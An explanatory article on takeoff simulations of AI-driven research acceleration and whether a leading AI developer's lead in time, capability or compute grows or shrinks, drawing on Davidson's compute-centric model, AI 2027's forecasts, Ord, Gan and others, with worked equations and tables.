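# Takeoff simulations and the gap between leading and trailing AI developers

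## What do these simulations track, and what is a lead?

A takeoff simulation is a mathematical model of how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human cognitive work to far exceeding it. Economists and forecasters build these models mainly to estimate how long that period would last and how capable AI would be at the end of it. People then use the results to argue about whether a company or country that enters takeoff slightly ahead would stay ahead, pull away or get caught. But few of the models include a rival, and "lead" can refer to several quantities, one of which can grow while another shrinks.

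Modellers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so their published takeoff lengths are seldom directly comparable. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which covers an economic growth model by the researcher Tom Davidson, defines takeoff as running from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in producing goods and services to AI that could automate all of them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, starts at an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It ends at superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts at the Automated Coder, a milestone of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. AI reaches this milestone when the leading company would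 rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Gan's takeoff ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain.

### The loop and its inputs

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. The paper cites signs that AI systems have begun adding to the workforce. The AI company Anthropic reports that AI systems carried out 1% of its research and development work on their own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad outline.

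Nearly all the models share three inputs: research labour, computing power and algorithms. The labour can be human or artificial. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides it into scientists' tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting surprising results, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code and making sure experiments do not crash. Developers need computing power, or compute, to train models, test ideas and run the AI workers themselves. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Algorithms are both an input to the research and what it improves, and better ones get more capability out of the same chips. Several models measure capability by effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, doubling the number of chips and making the algorithms five times as efficient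 gives ten times the effective compute.

A company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, while adding chips takes years of manufacturing and construction. This is why people are interested in a software intelligence explosion, which is rapid progress from AI improving algorithms and data without more chips. Whether one could happen depends heavily on the returns to software research, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as large a workforce. When returns are above 1, the growth in the workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. When returns are below 1, the workforce grows too slowly to offset that difficulty, and progress slows.

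Chan and colleagues list other factors that could slow progress. Experiments need compute, some tasks may resist automation, and a training run can take three months or more. Long training runs increase the generation time, which is the time it takes for an AI system to help build its successor, unless developers find a way around them, perhaps by improving the same model repeatedly.

The models also include a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the progress multiplier. If one week with AI achieves what five weeks without it would have, the multiplier is 5. The comparison is between two versions of the same project at the same date. Progress with a multiplier of 5 may be less than five times as fast as it was some years earlier, because the easy improvements may already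 have been made. Lifland admitted in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the original AI 2027 timelines model did not account for this.

Experts disagree about whether the loop would speed up. At a July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on, some participants expected gains to compound into an explosion, while others expected progress to level off well before that. They thought automation might stall for lack of scientific returns, the few tasks that AI cannot do might hold back everything else, or research might keep creating new kinds of work for humans. Modellers assume an answer to part of this dispute when they choose their equations. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a formula in which extra AI labour always increases research output, even when the compute for experiments stays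 fixed. They flag this as an important assumption, and it leaves little room for a hard bottleneck.

### Time, capability and compute

The leader is the developer, or bloc of developers, that is ahead, and the follower is the one behind. The time lead is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. The capability lead is the ratio of the leader's capability measure to the follower's on the same date.

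Suppose a leader's capability starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 2 in the first quarter, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 16 in the fourth. The follower takes the same path three months later.

| Date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 3 months |
| Month 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 times | 3 months |
| Month 9 | 64 | 8 | 8 times | 3 months |
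| Month 12 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 times | 3 months |

The follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader, but it goes from half the leader's capability to a sixteenth of it, only because progress accelerates. If both had doubled every quarter, the ratio would have stayed at 2, and if progress had been slowing down, the ratio would have shrunk.

If the ratio instead stays at 2, the lead is three months in the first quarter, because the leader takes that long to double. In the last quarter the leader doubles four times, so the same ratio is a lead of a little over three weeks.

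In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of AI 2027, argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take over the world, partly because the front-runner's lead would probably lengthen. He withdrew that last claim in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from discoveries open to everyone, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. Kokotajlo concluded that the lead in ideas would then grow slightly while the lead in time shrank dramatically.

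The follower also benefits from leakage, meaning ideas, model outputs and stolen model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model) that reach it from the leader.

So it matters which measure a claim is about. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" on which, once AI sets the pace of AI research, any capability gap "could only grow over time". This matches the capability column of the table but is false for the time column, and it need not hold for capability either if enough leaks or if progress slows. The more important measure depends on the leader's purpose. A leader that wants to pause for safety work needs to know how many months it has, while for taking over the world the ratio may matter more, as Kokotajlo partly conceded when a commenter on his review raised the point.

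The gap in time between a leader and a follower can be measured in more than one way. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the catch-up time, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing. Gan's follower starts with a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Catching up takes longer because the follower relies largely on the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

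Compute share is a different sort of quantity because it describes an input. It is the fraction of a stated total of AI computing power that one developer controls. The total matters because a fifth of one country's chips may be a much smaller share of the world's. A leader with 20% of some total has four times the compute of a follower with 5%. If the follower's algorithms are also half as efficient as the leader's, the leader has eight times the effective compute. In the AXRP interview, Lifland attributed OpenAI's early lead mostly to a head start in using much more compute than other companies. He thought the AI 2027 team could have foreseen a closer race if it had guessed that compute would spread out.

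### Where the follower is, if there is one

Most well-known takeoff models track a single frontier and include no rival developer. Davidson and Houlden simulate one developer's software progress after AI has taken over its research, holding its compute constant. The Full Takeoff Model represents one economy, with no separate developers, and has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is another economy-wide model driven by hardware and software research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation covers only the leading project. To estimate a gap with any of these models, a user has to add a follower, and the result then depends heavily on what they assume about it.

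The simplest thing to add is a delay, so that the follower copies the leader's path after a fixed interval, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars. The time lead is an input to this kind of model, so the model can show how much advantage a three-month lead would give, but not whether the lead would last.

Some modellers give each developer its own path and inputs. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research, which speeds up as its compute and capability grow, and it also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap each month through diffusion from the leader. After the starting date, the equations determine both the time lead and the capability lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows any number of developers. One set of terms describes how much each developer's improvements raise its own later productivity, and another describes how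 much they raise everyone else's. A group of developers can then be self-amplifying even when none of them would be alone. Modelling separate paths requires more parameters, and nobody has good measurements of several of them, especially the diffusion rate.

It is also possible to skip the two paths and write equations for the gap itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, does this for two economic blocs. In slightly simplified notation, the equation for technology is

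rate of change of Δx = φ + λΔx + βΔz

Here Δx is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology quality and the follower's, and Δz is the corresponding gap in how widely the two blocs use AI. The constant φ is a steady push in one direction, and β is how strongly wider use improves the technology. The gap grows in proportion to its size if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. Sytsma adds similar equations for deployment and hardware and looks for a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the rival cannot catch up. The equations do not depend on the absolute level of either bloc's technology, so converting the gap into months requires a growth rate. For the same reason, a twofold lead equalled three months in one quarter and three weeks in another.

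### Simulated, estimated and assigned numbers

The figures in this literature differ considerably as evidence. A parameter estimate is a claim about the world, based on data, surveys or judgement, that new data can correct. For example, Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research to estimate the returns to research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty.

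A simulation's output is conditional on its equations and inputs. Many modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, draw the returns to software research from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. A probability from such a simulation is the share of runs in which an outcome occurs, and it is only as reliable as the ranges and equations behind it. Davidson and Houlden call their own model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation", and Burtsev describes his numerical scenarios as "conditional demonstrations". The outputs are still useful for showing what follows from a set of beliefs and which of those beliefs matter most.

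A scenario is a story, and its writers assign the numbers. Readers can easily mistake the assigned numbers in AI 2027 for simulated ones, because the story was published with simulations. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation started from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the team used its compute forecasts in the story more or less directly. The takeoff forecast had some influence on the spacing of the milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, since moving the dates would have required a lot of rewriting. The writers also assumed a single, clearly dominant American company. OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began drafting in early 2024, and they kept the assumption after the race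 had started to look closer.

Assigned numbers can also become inputs to someone else's simulation. Gan takes an 18-month takeoff, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chooses the model's constants to reproduce them. A table in the paper labels each value as a scenario target, an assumption, a fitted value or an implication of the model. The model implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, which Gan notes is not a direct measurement. Because Gan took the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, its appearance in both sources reflects a single judgement.

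## How does one developer's growth curve imply a gap between two?

To work out the gap that a single growth curve implies, let S be a developer's software efficiency, meaning how much AI work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and suppose S grows as

dS/dt = k c^a S^(1+b)

The left-hand side is how fast S is rising. On the right, k sets the overall pace, and c is the developer's compute as a fraction of the leader's, so the leader's c is always 1. The exponent a sets how much compute matters. If a is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The shape of the curve depends on b. When b is zero, the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. Each improvement raises the percentage growth rate when b is positive and lowers it when b is negative.

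Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the equation from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, the flow of new ideas depends on research labour raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Another parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, the labour is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting this into Jones's model gives the equation above, with a = λ and b = λ − β. So b is positive when the returns to software research (λ divided by β) are greater than 1.

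Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a matching threshold and estimate that AI research is still below it. Progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if a one-unit gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase per unit at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think it has been rising.

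### The same curve, three months late

If the leader starts at S = 1, its equation solves to S = (1 − bkt)^(−1/b), or e^(kt) when b is zero. Take k = 1 per year, and a follower with the same compute that does everything three months later. Like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp, it stays exactly three months behind, whatever b is. The capability lead, which here is the leader's S divided by the follower's, depends on b:

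| Years from the start | b = 0.5 | b = 0 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 | 12.25 | 1.28 | 1.14 |

With b = 0.5, the leader is at 16 after 1.5 years and the follower is at about 7. After 1.9 years, they are at 400 and 33. The leader's curve reaches infinity at two years, when the follower is at 64 and three months from doing the same.

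Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, applies the same reasoning to national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. If the growth rate rises as an economy gets bigger, the ratio increases. Davidson gives the countries different starting sizes rather than a delay, but the two are equivalent as long as growth depends only on a country's own size, because the smaller country is then at an earlier point on the same curve.

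The b = 0.5 column is an extreme case because, with a also at 0.5, it implies that β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. If returns to software research are instead 1.2, the median that Davidson and Houlden use, and a stays at 0.5, then b is only about 0.08. The capability lead is then 1.34 after 1.9 years, instead of 12.25, and still only 1.5 after nearly five years, when the leader has improved 400-fold. Acceleration therefore widens a capability lead, but the effect can be very small if b is only just above zero.

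b can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Growth then slows because the parts that improved less limit overall progress, or because the improved parts reach a limit. For example, if code uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. b would then be positive for a while and later negative, and a follower on a pure delay would fall further behind in capability before recovering most of the loss.

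### Half the compute

Now suppose the follower reaches S = 1 three months after the leader and from then on has half the leader's compute. With a = 0.5 it progresses at 0.71 times the leader's speed from any given level, so each stretch of the curve takes it 1.41 times as long. If the leader reaches some level after t years, the follower reaches it after 0.25 + 1.41t years, and the time lead is

0.25 + 0.41t years

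With b = 0.5, the leader's curve turns vertical at t = 2 and the follower's about 1.08 years later, so the time lead has more than quadrupled. The capability lead after 1.9 years is also larger, at about 69, compared to 12 when compute is equal.

The gap is smaller when measured as Gan's calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. This lag is 0.76 years when the leader's curve turns vertical.

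The formula for the time lead does not contain b, so the follower's compute handicap adds five months to the lead for every year that the leader progresses, whether or not progress is accelerating. A faster takeoff can therefore leave the follower fewer months behind at a given capability level, because the leader reaches that level sooner and the lead has less time to grow. When the leader reaches S = 400, the lead is about 1.04 years if b is 0.5, but 2.7 years if b is zero. The follower's capability deficit on any one date may still be enormous.

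The result is sensitive to a. The follower's vertical point comes 2.25 years after the leader's if a is 1, and about seven and a half months after if a is 0.25. Ord's derivation counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the attempt was inconclusive. If labour is a poor substitute, having half the compute could be a bigger disadvantage than the example suggests.

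### What a fixed generation time does

The vertical asymptote in the b = 0.5 case depends on treating research as a smooth flow. Ord argues that this is misleading, because an improvement helps with the next one only after a full generation time. He therefore replaces the smooth equation with a step:

S(next generation) = S(this generation) + f(S)

where f(S) is what one trip around the loop adds. If every trip takes the same time, a developer completes only a finite number of them before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so S is still finite on that date, however steeply f rises. The same is true if generations get shorter but never go below some minimum. A rule that gives an asymptote when it operates continuously, such as growth proportional to S squared, gives doubly exponential growth instead, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

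Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and S to grow without limit. Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, there is no asymptote, even if each generation multiplies S by 2^S. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is one, even if each generation adds only 1/n to S.

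The b = 0.5 example can also be worked out in discrete generations, with equal compute and a generation time fixed at three months. Each generation adds what the smooth equation would add in three months if growth continued at its speed at the start of that generation. The follower is then exactly one generation behind.

| Years from the start | Leader, smooth growth | Leader, three-month generations | Capability lead, three-month generations |
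|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | vertical | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | (none) | 1,692 | 5.4 |

The time lead is still three months. The capability lead still grows, but much later, and it never becomes infinite. The follower with half the compute is still worse off, because it first passes the leader's three-year level fifteen months after the leader does.

Burtsev finds a related limit with a delayed version of the smooth equation. In it, R measures how strongly one gain feeds the next relative to how fast research is getting harder, and gains compound when R is above 1. With a fixed feedback delay, a small advantage can multiply by at most R per delay, however much research effort a developer adds. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the advantage can at most double every six months.

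Generation times could fall. Ord notes that some loops are already very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software around a model in seconds. But these loops cover only a small part of AI research, and he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He thinks each loop probably has a minimum length, so in the takeoff he sketches, growth starts exponential at a human pace, speeds up while generations get shorter, becomes exponential again at a machine pace, and then levels off.

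Suppose each generation improves S by 10% and the generation time falls from three months to one week. A follower that stays three months behind is at first one generation back, so the capability lead is a ratio of 1.1. Once both developers produce a new generation every week, the follower is thirteen generations back and the ratio is about 3.5. It stays there until the leader starts to level off, and then falls towards 1.

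A follower can therefore fall far behind even if the growth curve has no asymptote. Ord expects AI-driven research to widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also notes that a plain tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of human-only progress each year without changing the shape of the curve. In the exponential example, raising k from 1 to 10 for both developers would increase the leader's capability from 1.28 to about 12 times the follower's, while the time lead stayed at three months. The b = 0.5 curve reaches that ratio only five weeks before it turns vertical.

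### Progress that both sides share

So far, each developer's speed has depended only on its own efficiency and compute. Kokotajlo's two arguments about soft takeoff depend on what happens when developers also use progress made elsewhere.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even in a gradual, widely spread takeoff. Many people thought such a takeoff would prevent this. Kokotajlo took as given a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of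 a 30-year lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and he thought an AI project could get that far ahead. He put the chance that some project would have a decisive advantage within reach at 30% or more.

He used a simple model to argue that the lead would last. In it, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use the published discoveries, so the one with the largest hoard has the most to work with and discovers slightly faster. He also argued that if research sped up 10 to 100 times, leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because they depend on people and institutions that would still work at a human pace. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

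In the scenario he thought likely, a one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which implies a pace 30 to 300 times that of the Industrial Revolution. His initial forecast was slower, at 10 to 100 times. At that pace, six months would equal 5 to 50 years of progress, which reaches his 30-year mark only towards the top of the range.

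*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* keeps the argument about 30-year leads. But it says that if the leading project produces only a small part of the progress it uses, holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the 20th century.

A small model shows what has to be true for this to hold. Let x be the number of ideas a project can use, and let it grow as

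dx/dt = αx + w

where αx is what the project discovers itself and w is the flow of public discoveries, which is the same for everyone. Subtracting the follower's equation from the leader's removes w, so the gap in ideas grows at the rate α however much is public. What happens to the time lead depends on whether w changes. If w is constant, both projects are on the same curve, one later than the other, and the time lead does not move. This is true even if most ideas are public. For the time lead to shrink, the public flow has to speed up, so that the follower passes each point on the curve with more help than the leader had there.

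Suppose the public flow speeds up in step with everything else, so the share of new ideas the leader finds in-house stays the same. The table shows how a three-year lead changes by the time general progress is ten times faster. The lead is the gap in ideas divided by the current pace of progress, and the last column converts it back to the original pace.

| Share of new ideas found in-house | Time lead | Worth at the original pace |
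|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 9.5 years |
| 30% | 7 months | 6 years |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |

The top row shows the case the 2019 argument depends on, and the bottom row shows the case in the review, where 90% of the leader's ideas are public. Kokotajlo also suggested in the review that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. This model does not support that if the share stays at 30%, because the lead is then worth only six years. The share would have to rise during takeoff, perhaps because leading companies stopped publishing.

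The two arguments differ over whether shared progress speeds up when the leader's own progress does. Even if the 2019 argument about leaks is right that spying does not speed up, public research by other AI-assisted projects may, so the lead may still not be safe.

Hoarding also has a drawback that the model leaves out. According to the review, a project that does not sell its innovations earns less and may lose to projects that do. Burtsev compares two imagined groups of developers, using numbers he chose for illustration. In the closed group, labs share little and gradually drift apart. Strong sharing takes the open group from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, even with 20% less research effort, while the closed group takes 6.1 years.

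Davidson regards copying as the strongest objection to his argument that one country could outgrow the rest. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo and Davidson (2025) argued about whether such an effort would be needed. Kokotajlo repeated that copying happens at a human pace, so if the leader were moving at 100 times normal speed, rivals would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, which is easier because the copier starts with clues. Davidson was picturing a follower with AI about as good as the leader's, while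 Kokotajlo was picturing one with only human engineers or much weaker AI. Kokotajlo agreed that with similar AI on both sides, copying could speed up almost as much as invention. Davidson agreed that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month delay could leave the follower's AI too weak to copy in time.

The speed of copying therefore depends on the capability lead. The follower's AI can copy quickly when the capability ratio is small, so the time lead shrinks. When the ratio is large, copying is slow and the follower is closer to the pure delay of the worked example, in which accelerating progress widens the ratio further. Davidson added that the follower would get about equally good AI once the explosion died down, and might then have years to catch up in industry. Kokotajlo doubted that the leader would leave the follower alone for that long.

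## What does the compute-centric takeoff model say about followers?

The Full Takeoff Model simulates a whole economy in which AI gradually takes over both ordinary work and research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used it to estimate the time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, and his median was about three years. He counted a task once AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that adopting AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. The AI Futures Project later built on this work. The model contains only one frontier, but people still use it to argue about races between developers.

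### A 10,000-fold gap

Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI, meaning AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks, with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed. His median estimate for 2020 algorithms was 10^36 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). It came mostly from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which drew on comparisons with brains and on trends in machine learning. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

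His best guess was that AI able to perform 20% of tasks would need a ten-thousandth as much effective compute as AGI, or 10^32 FLOP. He weighted the tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. He thought that the gap could plausibly be anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold, because the evidence was weak and pointed in different directions:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold.
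- People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher. If that relationship held for much larger brains, a gap of 10-fold to 100-fold might be enough.
- Learning tasks that take months may need far more compute than learning tasks that take seconds, which suggests a gap above 100,000-fold.
- Companies may find half-automated jobs so awkward that partial automation becomes practical only shortly before full automation. This suggests a smaller gap.

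A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that several of these figures are lower bounds, so Davidson should have used the largest one instead of something like an average. The brain comparison, for instance, doesn't account for how much easier some tasks are for AI than others. If the reviewer is right, the gap is probably wider than 10,000-fold and takeoff is probably slower, at least within this framework.

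How long the crossing takes depends on how fast the world's largest training run grows:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

The growth rate of the left-hand side is the sum of the three growth rates on the right. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows by 30% a year and hardware and software by 40% each. The total is 110% a year, compounded continuously, so a millionfold gap takes about 13 years to cross.

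### Investment and automation

In the simulation, investors "wake up" to the potential of AI when it can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, spending on software research grows by 25% a year and spending on hardware research by 17%. World spending on AI chips doubles every three years. The share of those chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles hardware efficiency about five times and software efficiency about 1.25 times. The software figure, which is the returns to software research, is close to the median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used later. Davidson called his estimate of past software spending "shaky".

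In a simple version of the calculation, crossing the 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes about eight years with human investment alone. Effective compute grows roughly fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. In the full model, which includes more bottlenecks, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without automation.

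To add automation, Davidson uses the model's three production functions. The inputs, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term. All three are CES functions, in which more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. If people and AI do all the work and there is no capital, the function looks like this:

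Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and y is the amount of work done on a task. When ρ is negative, the tasks that get the least work limit total output.

Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which then gets 1/(1 − x) times as much work. If AI does the same amount on its own tasks, total output rises by that factor too. If AI labour is unlimited, only the human tasks hold output back, and it rises by a factor of

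1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The same reasoning applies to research, where output is the research done in a year.

The full model also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do. These tasks require machinery in goods production and hardware research, and compute for experiments in software research. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no extra machinery would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

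In each time step of the model, the effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Research and economic output then rise, which makes the next run bigger. This feedback shortens takeoff from 12 years to about five when every input is at its best-guess value.

### The three-year result

Epoch AI wrote the code for the simulation and ran it 10,000 times with different inputs, as described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. A tenth took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5 years.

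The median is below five years partly because Davidson redrew inputs that implied AI could already do much more than it could in 2023, which reduced the median gap to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be speeding up research considerably when takeoff began. The median was 4.3 years when measured on research tasks alone.

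After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept a median takeoff length of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. The median date for full automation was 2043. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has medians of 3.6 years and 2045. With a median training requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, takeoff took 1.7 years and the date moved to 2033.

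These forecasts date from 2023, when Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That starting point is now out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 26% for its own research and development, although that covers one company and uses a different measure.

Davidson ranked the inputs by how much they changed the length of takeoff:

1. the compute needed to train AGI
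2. the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks
3. how much research speeds up when research effort doubles
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far giving AI more time to think can replace a larger training run

The first input matters so much because it has two effects. The gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so a low requirement limits its size. A low requirement also means that takeoff starts while the largest run uses only a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

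The ranking comes from changing one input at a time from a conservative to an aggressive value while keeping the others at their best guesses, as described in the code repository for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*. Epoch AI called this sensitivity analysis "superficial". An input could matter little at the best-guess values and a great deal at other values, so the reviewer asked for averages over all the simulations and for tests of pairs of inputs. None of the seven inputs describes a developer's compute share or leakage between developers. These inputs affect the length of takeoff, but a lead could depend on quite different factors.

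### One largest run and no rival

The model represents developers only through the "biggest training run", which has no named owner, and it doesn't include a second-biggest run. Once the biggest run is large enough for AI to do a task, AI can do that task throughout the world's economy and research, provided there are enough chips to run the AI. The model also has only one level of software, which all the world's software research improves, so in effect every useful idea reaches the frontier project immediately.

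The model's closest measure of a developer's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing power used in the largest training run. In Davidson's simulations, this fraction reaches about 10% a few years after investors recognize AI's potential. At most about ten runs of that size could happen at once, even if nobody used chips for anything else. This suggests a fairly small number of frontier developers, but we can't tell from the model whether there would be one or several.

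The *Takeoff speeds report* includes Davidson's argument about leads as one reason to care about takeoff speed. A faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so other things equal, there would be fewer important developers and a higher chance that one gained a decisive strategic advantage. This argument is not a result of the simulation, and according to the report, the framework has no straightforward way to predict when AI would give its controller such an advantage. The argument holds only if the spread of ideas speeds up less than progress itself, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed in 2025 about whether it would.

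Davidson reports how fast software improves at different times before full automation, so we can still work out what a given delay would mean. The last column below applies each rate to a follower whose software is three months behind.

| Years before full automation | Median time for software to double | Leader's software advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 1.06 times |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 1.07 times |
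| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.16 times |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 2.4 times |

A three-month delay therefore makes little difference until the last year or so. Davidson expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. At one doubling a month, the same delay would give the leader an eightfold advantage.

In the model, a follower with half the leader's software efficiency is almost three years behind when full automation is ten years away, but only about ten weeks behind when full automation is one year away.

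### Adding a follower with less compute

To simulate a follower, someone would first have to reduce its share of the world's chips. Suppose its largest run has a quarter of the leader's compute and uses the same software. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as it does late in the simple calculation without automation, the follower is 18 months behind. If the 10,000-fold gap takes three years to cross, average growth is about 22-fold a year and the follower is a little over five months behind.

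To represent a follower with a lasting disadvantage, such as restricted access to chips, the user must lower both the starting share of compute in the largest run and the cap on that share. In the model, the share triples every year until it reaches the cap, so a follower that started with a quarter of the leader's share but had the same cap would reach it about 15 months after the leader and then have equal compute.

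The follower also needs its own research inputs, including researchers, compute for experiments, a starting level of software, and chips to run AI researchers. Davidson caps the last of these, for all software research combined, at about 20% of the world's compute, so the user would have to split that share between the developers. Hardware efficiency could stay the same for both if they bought from the same suppliers, but not if export controls kept the best chips from the follower.

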